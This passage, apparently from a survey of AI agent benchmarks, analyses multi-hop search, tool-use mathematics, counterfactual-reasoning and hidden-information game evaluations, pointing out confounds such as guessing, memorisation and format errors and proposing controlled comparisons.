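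The questions don't describe the path or list identifying attributes of the answer. One is, "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The designers masked names in the encyclopedia so that an agent can find each person on the reference path only from the previous person's page. The agent finds Kane's brother Chad on Kane's page, Chad's stepmother Nicole on Chad's page, and Nicole's husband, Graham, on Nicole's page. It has to decide that a brother's stepmother is worth looking up. It also has to assume that the brothers have the same father, which the three facts don't establish.

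The designers built each question from a pair of linked Wikipedia pages by removing the direct link and finding the shortest remaining path between them. A question passed the automatic checks only if the model Qwen3-235B answered it correctly with the full chain of facts, but failed with no evidence and whenever any one fact was missing. Two researchers reviewed about 450 questions that passed and kept 200. Some of the rejected chains had logical gaps or did not address the question, so the automatic checks were not enough. Of the final questions, 55% have two hops, 31% have three and the rest have more.

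Because the path is known, the benchmark can measure searching and combining separately. An agent counts as having sufficient knowledge if it visited the page for each hop or can supply the missing facts when asked directly, as in "Kane Cornes has brother ___". It also counts if a second model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited. The knowledge use score rises when the agent answers correctly with sufficient knowledge, and falls when it fails to use that knowledge or answers without it. A similar score for refusals rewards agents that decline to answer only when they lack sufficient knowledge.

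| Model | Sufficient knowledge (%) | Knowledge use | Appropriate refusal | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5 | 24.2 | 6.6 | 21.5 |

Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B had sufficient knowledge for almost the same share of questions, but Grok-4 answered more than twice as many correctly. A single accuracy score would not have shown that the difference arose after the search. The ability to combine facts may not explain all of that difference, though, because the direct prompts tell a model which relation matters. An agent may know who Kane's brother is without realising that the brother is relevant.

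The paper also examines why agents fail despite having sufficient knowledge. It gives the model the question again with only the relevant pages it had visited. If the model still fails, the paper calls this forgetting. If it now succeeds, the clutter of the original search had led it astray. For Grok-4, the rates were 23.65% and 27.70%. (The paper defines both as shares of failures, which should add up to 100%, but the figures match 35 and 41 of the 148 questions for which Grok-4 had sufficient knowledge.)

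Averaged over all the models, forgetting was about 10 points more common than being led astray, and the paper concludes that forgetting is the main bottleneck. The five models with the most correct answers don't fit that conclusion. Being led astray was more common for four of them, and the two rates were equal for the fifth, o3. Long, messy searches seem to hurt these models at least as much as difficulty combining the facts.

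Even these questions don't guarantee that a model works through every hop. GPT-OSS-120B had sufficient knowledge for 16% of the questions but answered 24% correctly, so it lacked that knowledge for at least a third of the questions it got right. The first automatic check ruled out only what Qwen3-235B could answer from memory, and other models have memorized different facts. The paper also doesn't report accuracy by number of hops, so its results don't show whether longer chains are harder.

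### ToolMATH

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) report accuracy by number of hops in *TOOLMATH*. They turned the steps of worked solutions to competition mathematics problems into small programs that a model can call as tools. A language model then counted each problem's hops. Steps that can run in parallel share a hop, and a step that needs an earlier result starts a new one, so the count measures dependence between steps and not just the number of steps.

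The table gives the percentage of problems solved with exactly the right tools and with none. It leaves out problems with one hop or more than six, because those groups seem to contain only about 5 to 15 problems each.

| Model and condition | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | 6 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, right tools | 88 | 82 | 83 | 72 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no tools | 88 | 83 | 86 | 68 | 45 |
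| Qwen2.5-7B, right tools | 84 | 82 | 78 | 68 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no tools | 76 | 53 | 40 | 28 | 21 |

Accuracy falls with more hops even when the model has the right tools, so having irrelevant tools to choose from can't fully explain the drop. The growing number of calls can't fully explain it either, because accuracy also falls when the model makes no calls. The tools help Qwen2.5-7B more at four hops than at two, probably because they do calculations that it would otherwise get wrong.

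This separates hops from tool calls but not from solution length, because a model without tools still has to write out more steps when a problem has more hops. Problems with more hops may also involve harder mathematics. To isolate the effect of dependence between steps, the designers would need to compare problems that have the same number of calculations, some arranged in a chain and others side by side.

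For the strongest models, the number of hops is a poor measure of how many interactions a problem requires. With relevant tools available, GPT-5 solved 99.2% of the problems but called a tool on only 3.9% of them. It could do the rest by reasoning alone or from memory, as the source problems and their solutions have been public since 2021.

On a harder set of 329 problems, the solve rate does not fall steadily as the number of hops increases. With the right tools and a prompt to plan first, Qwen2.5-7B solved 60% of the three-hop problems, 54% of the five-hop ones and 77% of the seven-hop ones. Choi and colleagues wrote 362 tools for this set, about 1.1 per problem. Some tools may therefore carry out several hops in one call, so a problem labelled as seven hops might need only one or two interactions. The selection of problems may also affect the results, because the set consists of those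 for which the automatically extracted tools had not led to a validated solution.

### What a high interaction count adds

A low interaction count can reveal a shortcut. Pang and colleagues have an agent try each training question they generate. If it succeeds in fewer than a set number of tool-call turns, they rewrite the question because it may have a shortcut. In *LiveBrowseComp*, agents finished many BrowseComp questions within very few turns, as if confirming an answer they already suspected. These short runs mostly disappeared on questions about recent events.

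An agent can make dozens of searches and still ignore the documents that would complete the chain, so a high search count doesn't show that it combined what it found. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. When a search returned evidence supporting the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

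In the running benchmark, an agent that makes four interactions on a medium task may have followed the chain, or it may have read the extension in the order record, looked up two unrelated records and submitted the answer. The logs differ between these cases. If the agent followed the chain, its second query contains the warehouse's identifier from the order record, and its third contains the manager's name from the warehouse record. Even then, the log is evidence that the agent can carry out a chain, but not that it can discover one, because the task instructions already include looking for a warehouse and a manager.

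## Checking that counterfactual tasks need counterfactual reasoning

A hard task in the running benchmark could require all of its hops but no counterfactual reasoning. The agent might read all six records only to make an ordinary forecast. To check for this, designers first have to define "counterfactual", because benchmarks use the word for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "counterfactual"

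The strictest definition of counterfactual reasoning comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. In his definition, a counterfactual question concerns one particular case. The solver uses what happened to infer the hidden conditions of that case, changes one thing, and predicts the result with those hidden conditions kept the same.

Suppose a company's deliveries follow this rule:

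Y = X + U

Y is the number of days an order arrives late. X is 1 if the slow carrier took the order and 0 if the fast one did. U is the combined effect of everything else, such as weather and traffic, and is negative when things go better than usual. One order went by the slow carrier (X = 1) and arrived three days late (Y = 3). How late would it have been with the fast carrier?

1. Infer the hidden conditions: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
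2. Change X to 0 and keep U at 2.
3. Predict the result: Y = 0 + 2 = 2.

The order would still have been two days late. An intervention question concerns what happens on average if the company sends orders by the fast carrier. If U averages zero, the average is Y = 0 + 0 = 0, so orders arrive on time on average. Both questions set X to 0, but only the answer about the particular order depends on its history. An agent that answers "on time" for that order has skipped the inference about U.

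Other benchmarks change the rule itself, or correct something the agent has already learned. The same equation can illustrate all four meanings:

| Meaning | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's counterfactual | How late would this order have been with the fast carrier? | 2 days |
| Effect of an intervention | How late are orders on average if they all go by the fast carrier? | 0 days |
| Altered rule | If the slow carrier added four days instead of one, how late would this order have been? | 6 days |
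| Revision after a correction | The order was actually five days late, not three. What was U? | 4 days |

Each question takes only a little arithmetic, so calling a task counterfactual does not establish how difficult it is.

### Whether the answer depends on what happened

To answer the running benchmark's sample hard question, the agent adds the travel time from the nearest warehouse to the dispatch date of order 1182 and compares the result with the promised date. It never uses the date the order actually arrived. An agent forecasting the arrival of a new order would do the same calculation, so the question tests reasoning about an intervention, not counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense.

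The designers could rewrite the task so that the order's history matters. Suppose the order left on 1 March and the company promised it by 5 March. Its route normally takes four days, but it arrived on 8 March. A backlog at the customer's local depot had delayed every parcel by the same number of days. The route from the nearest warehouse normally takes two days. An agent that uses only the normal travel time will answer 3 March, which is on time. An agent that also infers the three-day delay will answer 6 March, which is late. The task has to state that the backlog would have affected both routes equally, because the agent can't infer that from the dates alone.

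To check whether a task needs this inference, the designers can change only the actual arrival date. The correct answer to the original task stays the same. In the rewritten task, moving the arrival from 8 March to 6 March shortens the delay to one day, so the correct answer becomes 4 March. If an agent's answer to the rewritten task doesn't change, the agent is forecasting from normal travel times.

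The designers can also test the steps separately. They can ask in one question how much longer than normal the order took, and in another state the three-day delay and ask when the order would have arrived by the other route. An agent that answers both correctly but fails the full task probably didn't recognise that the past delay mattered.

### When counterfactual questions are the easiest

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025) found counterfactual questions easier than simple ones. Its benchmark, MMEVOKE, tests how well models that handle text and images take in recent facts. A simple question might show a Nobel laureate and ask who shared the prize. GPT-4o wrote a counterfactual question and a three-hop question for each of 568 simple questions from the benchmark.

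The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the stored answer under two conditions. In one, the researchers had trained the model on the new facts. In the other, a model without this training received the necessary text with the question. The last row is calculated from the published scores, as explained below.

| Questions | After training (%) | With the text supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|
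| Simple | 16.6 | 55.6 |
| Three-hop | 12.2 | 40.5 |
| Counterfactual | 70.4 | 76.6 |
| Counterfactual, corrected for yes-or-no guessing | 40.8 | 53.2 |

The answer format may explain much of this. Jiang and colleagues also scored how many words each response shared with the stored answer. For simple and three-hop questions, the two scores differ widely, but for counterfactual questions they are identical in every condition. This would happen if the stored answers and the model's responses were all single words, such as "yes" and "no". The paper doesn't describe the answer format or report a score for guessing.

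If the questions are yes-or-no and the two answers are equally common, guessing would score 50%. Correcting for guessing would make counterfactual questions slightly harder than simple ones when the model has the text, though still easier than three-hop questions. After training, counterfactual questions would still be the easiest by a wide margin, even with this correction. But if about 70% of the stored answers were "no", a model that always answered "no" would score as well as the trained model did.

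Results on the 304 counterfactual questions about news add to the doubt. The trained model scored 74.0%, while an untrained model given the text scored 65.5%. On simple news questions, the untrained model with the text did much better, scoring 55.6% against the trained model's 17.4%. If the trained model had been working out consequences from the facts, it would be odd for it to have an advantage only on the counterfactual questions. Training may instead have changed how often it answered "yes".

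Designers can check this by reporting how often each answer is correct and what a model scores without the text or the picture.

### Open and closed answers in WhatIfBench

Asking for a full explanation makes guessing harder, but it also changes what the score measures. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses 220 broad questions with no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. A judge model divides each response into causal links and calculates the share that the response clearly supports. It also scores the response against requirements written for that question, and the final score is the average of the two.

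The researchers ran the same six models on two benchmarks with short, fixed answers. IfQA contains general-knowledge questions with a counterfactual premise, while in CounterBench models get formal causal rules and must give an outcome. The table shows each model's score, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | WhatIfBench, open answers | IfQA, closed answers | CounterBench, closed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
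| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 (1) | 92.6 (2) | 83.6 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 (2) | 91.9 (3) | 80.0 (4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 (3) | 90.0 (5) | 78.3 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 (4) | 90.4 (4) | 85.7 (1) |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 (5) | 93.0 (1) | 76.7 (6) |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 (6) | 89.7 (6) | 80.0 (3) |

The rankings change a good deal, but the answer format can't be the only reason, because the rankings differ most between the two closed benchmarks, IfQA and CounterBench. Their rank correlation is −0.26, while WhatIfBench's is 0.37 with IfQA and 0.20 with CounterBench. Chance also affects the rankings. The IfQA scores span only 3.3 points, and the percentages fit a set of 700 questions, which would give each score a 95% interval of about plus or minus 2 points. To isolate the effect of format, designers would have to ask the same questions in both formats.

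A low score on WhatIfBench may reflect general trouble with causal explanation rather than trouble with counterfactuals in particular. Wang and colleagues classified the faults in responses that scored below 60. One fault, premise drift, is specific to "what if" questions and occurs when the response departs from the imagined situation. It appeared in 14.5% to 38.8% of each model's weak responses. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common in every model, at 49.3% to 70.3%, and a model could just as easily leave out a step when explaining a real event.

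The benchmark's ranking also correlates at 0.94 with a general index of model ability. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but a test of clear explanation on any subject might have ranked them similarly. Factual "why" questions, scored the same way, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the counterfactual premise.

### Familiar and altered laws in SciGame

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning in a world with altered rules by pairing each counterfactual task with a factual one. An agent investigates a simulated system, such as a pendulum, and submits a formula that predicts its behaviour. The system follows a real scientific law in the factual version and a modified law in the counterfactual version. The inputs, measurements and answer format are the same in both.

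The benchmark has two standards of success. Under the weak standard, the formula's predictions must be accurate on inputs the agent has not seen. Under the strict standard, the formula must also match the true one exactly. With the same four observations, the nine models met the strict standard in 58.6% of runs on original historical laws, according to the paper's text, and in none on the altered ones. (The nine scores in the paper's table average 52.4%.)

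Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting the altered ones. GPT-6 Astra's results on the 20 historical laws show that other explanations are possible:

| Observations | Original, accurate predictions (%) | Original, exact formula (%) | Altered, accurate predictions (%) | Altered, exact formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 36.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Four, chosen in advance | 100 | 66.7 | 20.0 | 0 |
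| As many as the agent wants | 100 | 63.3 | 95.0 | 1.7 |

The model could often write down an original law from memory, without observing anything, so the comparison is partly between recalling a formula and discovering one.

Many of the altered laws are also more complicated. A real pendulum's period depends on the square root of its length and not on the mass of the bob. The changes listed for the pendulum include making the period depend on mass and adding an interaction between mass and length. A formula with a scale, a power of length, a power of mass and one interaction has four unknown numbers. If the agent already knew the form of the formula, four observations could at best determine those numbers, leaving none to check that form.

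GPT-6 Astra could accept many altered laws once it had enough evidence. The share of runs in which it made accurate predictions on altered historical laws rose from 20% to 95% when it could query freely. On altered versions of the benchmark's 24 laws from papers published between April and September 2026, its success rate under the weak standard rose from 41.7% with four preset observations to 65.3% with eight.

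The model still almost never found the exact formula for an altered historical law. Zhao and colleagues report that powerful models tend to fit polynomials, which can predict well without matching the true law's form. A benchmark that reported only exact matches would give the same score to this model and to one that kept applying the familiar law.

The best evidence that familiarity hurts performance comes from a version in which the agent receives one formula containing both laws, so it only has to work out which applies, not discover the extra terms. With four observations of a historical law, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra made accurate predictions in every run, on both original and altered laws. But DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 96.7% on original laws to 58.3% on altered ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. Without observations, both of these models nearly always used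 the original law, so they may have kept using it even when the observations contradicted it.

### Why altered laws take more queries

When agents could query freely, their successful runs took many more queries on altered laws than on original ones. On the laws from 2026, successful runs on an original law most often took three to six queries, and most took no more than 16. Successful runs on an altered law mostly took between 9 and 64, though a few of GPT-6 Astra's took more than 256. Zhao and colleagues attribute the extra queries to agents having to overturn familiar expectations.

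The models are unlikely to have memorised laws published after their training data ends. General scientific knowledge still helped, since GPT-6 Astra predicted 23.6% of the original laws from 2026 without any observations and none of the altered ones. The shapes of the formulas probably also make the altered laws harder to find. One original law is a straight line relating pressure to the temperature at which a mineral changes structure, and the altered version is a curve that meets this line at both ends. An agent would need more measurements to find the curve, whichever law was familiar.

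Failed runs also produce high query counts. Across all the tasks with free querying, successful runs averaged 1.3 to 2.5 observations and failed runs averaged 7 to 20. The average for successful runs is low largely because tasks with a supplied formula usually take one query. More queries can therefore be associated with success on a harder kind of task but with failure across all these tasks.

Free querying also tests whether an agent stops querying at the right time. GPT-5.6 Terra made accurate predictions for 30.6% of the altered laws from 2026 when it was given four observations, but only 5.6% when it chose its own observations.

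To separate familiarity from complexity, designers could remove the scientific setting and give agents the same original and altered formulas with neutral input names, such as A and B instead of length and mass. If the altered formulas were still much harder, complexity would explain at least part of the difference. If the gap disappeared, familiarity with the original laws would be the more likely cause.

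### Five levels of hidden-information games

In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) used both difficulty levels and a test they call counterfactual on the same 474 games. Each game hides something, such as a number, a sequence or a network. The agent knows only the rules and must ask questions until it can submit an answer. In a simple example, it has to find a number from 1 to 4 by asking whether the number is odd, is greater than 2 or equals a particular value.

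Each game has five levels, which differ mainly in the number of possibilities. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 58.65 | 47.47 | 42.41 | 37.55 | 32.28 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 59.92 | 45.38 | 45.40 | 40.20 | 36.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.61 | 54.87 | 45.43 | 44.37 | 40.53 |
| Claude-4.5 | 81.86 | 76.16 | 73.21 | 69.83 | 67.09 |
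| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74.68 | 67.51 | 63.50 | 62.45 | 59.28 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 81.31 | 76.46 | 72.53 | 72.83 | 67.93 |

Every model scores lower at level 5 than at level 1, but two models improve slightly along the way. DeepSeek-3.2 rises by 0.02 points from level 2 to level 3, and Gemini-3.1-pro by 0.30 from level 3 to level 4. One game is worth about 0.21 points, so these rises are too small to be meaningful by themselves. Most of the falls between neighbouring levels are also small. If each level were a separate sample of 474 games, only five of the 24 changes between neighbouring levels would be clearly larger than chance, and four of those are from level 1 to level 2. Because the same games appear at every level, a game-by-game comparison would be more precise.

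A larger set of possibilities usually takes more questions to search, as with the hidden lists in InteractBench, though the reasoning behind each question may barely change. Higher levels therefore tend to require longer interactions and give the agent more information to keep track of.

The researchers also chose the games partly by how models performed on them. In a pilot with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, they removed games with success rates above 90% or below 10%, and games on which the models' results differed suspiciously. Games that are nearly always solved or failed leave little room for a drop between levels, so removing them probably made the average drop larger, though it didn't guarantee a drop because the filter applied to whole games. Removing games on which models disagreed may also have made the six models' results look more alike.

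We can't tell from the reported turn counts how much of the drop comes from game length. Fan and colleagues average turns only over solved games and combine all five levels into one figure per model. GPT-5.4 averages 7.92 turns and Claude-4.5 averages 12.93, but Claude-4.5 solves 1.5 times as many games. GPT-5.4's average may be lower partly because it fails the games that take longest.

### Format errors and full evidence

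In these games, one badly formatted message ends the run. The paper counts format errors for four models without giving the total number of runs. If the counts cover all 2,370 combinations of game and level, the shares are:

| Model | Failed runs | Format errors | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | about 1,335 | 171 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | about 1,292 | 195 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 1,205 | 122 | 10% |
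| Gemini-3.1-pro | about 611 | 316 | 52% |

About half of the best model's failures would then not involve a wrong answer. Format errors could also produce a drop in success between levels. If each message has a 2% chance of being badly formatted, about 13% of seven-turn games and 25% of fourteen-turn games will end in a format error. If games at level 5 took twice as many turns as those at level 1, format errors alone would lower success by about 12 points, close to Gemini-3.1-pro's whole drop of 13.4. Reporting format errors by level would show how much of the drop they explain.

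The researchers also removed the need to search by giving the model the answer to every possible question at the start. Success rates changed little. Qwen3-max rose from 43.7% to 46.3% and GPT-5.4 from 49.2% to 54.8%, while DeepSeek-3.2 fell from 45.5% to 42.5% and Gemini-3.1-pro from 74.2% to 70.8%. Choosing good questions does not seem to be the main difficulty for these models. However, a full list of answers can be long, and the model then has to pick out the useful ones.

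These results would be more informative about the levels if the paper broke them down by level. The number of questions the agent has to ask could not explain a drop that remained with full evidence, while searching or format errors would probably explain one that disappeared.

After four models solved games with full evidence, each had to name the observations it did not need. The researchers deleted those observations and tested the models again. The models had discarded between 62% and 83% of the observations, and their success fell by 13 to 24 points. Designers who want to know which facts a task requires should therefore test this by removing facts rather than by asking a model.

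### Correcting one observation

In the test that Fan and colleagues call counterfactual revision, the game gives a false answer to the agent's second question and corrects it on the next turn. The agent then has to discard anything it inferred from the false answer and keep the rest. Gemini-3.1-pro's success rate fell from 74.21% to 57.56%.

This tests revision after a correction, not counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense. The agent only learns that one of its beliefs about the actual game was wrong, and never has to work out what would have happened under different conditions.

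The test is still easier to interpret than the difference between levels, because the researchers kept the games and levels the same and changed only one thing. They also tried adding irrelevant text to the rules and answers, which helps show whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The table gives the fall in success in percentage points.

| Model | From level 1 to level 5 | With irrelevant text | With one corrected answer |
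|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 26.4 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 23.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 13.4 | 3.9 | 16.7 |

The correction reduced every model's success more than the irrelevant text did. Extra length doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because putting the full record of another game before the current one slightly raised success for all four models.

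The accuracy a model lost between levels was a poor predictor of how well it handled the correction. Of the four models, Gemini-3.1-pro lost the least accuracy from level 1 to level 5 and the most after a correction. It was also the only one that lost more from the correction than from the change in level. Reporting only accuracy by level would have made Gemini-3.1-pro look the least affected by harder tasks and hidden its trouble with corrected evidence.

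Some of that trouble may have causes other than a failure to revise beliefs. The false answer can lead the agent to waste its next question, and an unexpected message may cause more format errors, which were already common for this model. One comparison would give the agent a true answer and confirm it on the next turn, which adds a similar message but leaves nothing to revise. Another would delete the false answer and the correction from the record, leaving only the true answer. If the success rate then recovered, the model's difficulty would lie in replacing a belief rather than in the game itself.

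The same test could be run on the running benchmark by having the tool return the wrong carrier for a warehouse and correct it in the next response. If accuracy on hard tasks fell from 48% to 35%, but stayed at 48% when the tool instead confirmed a correct carrier, that would be good evidence that the model struggles to revise what it has learned. This result would not explain the original drop between the medium and hard tiers, because none of the original hard tasks contains a correction.
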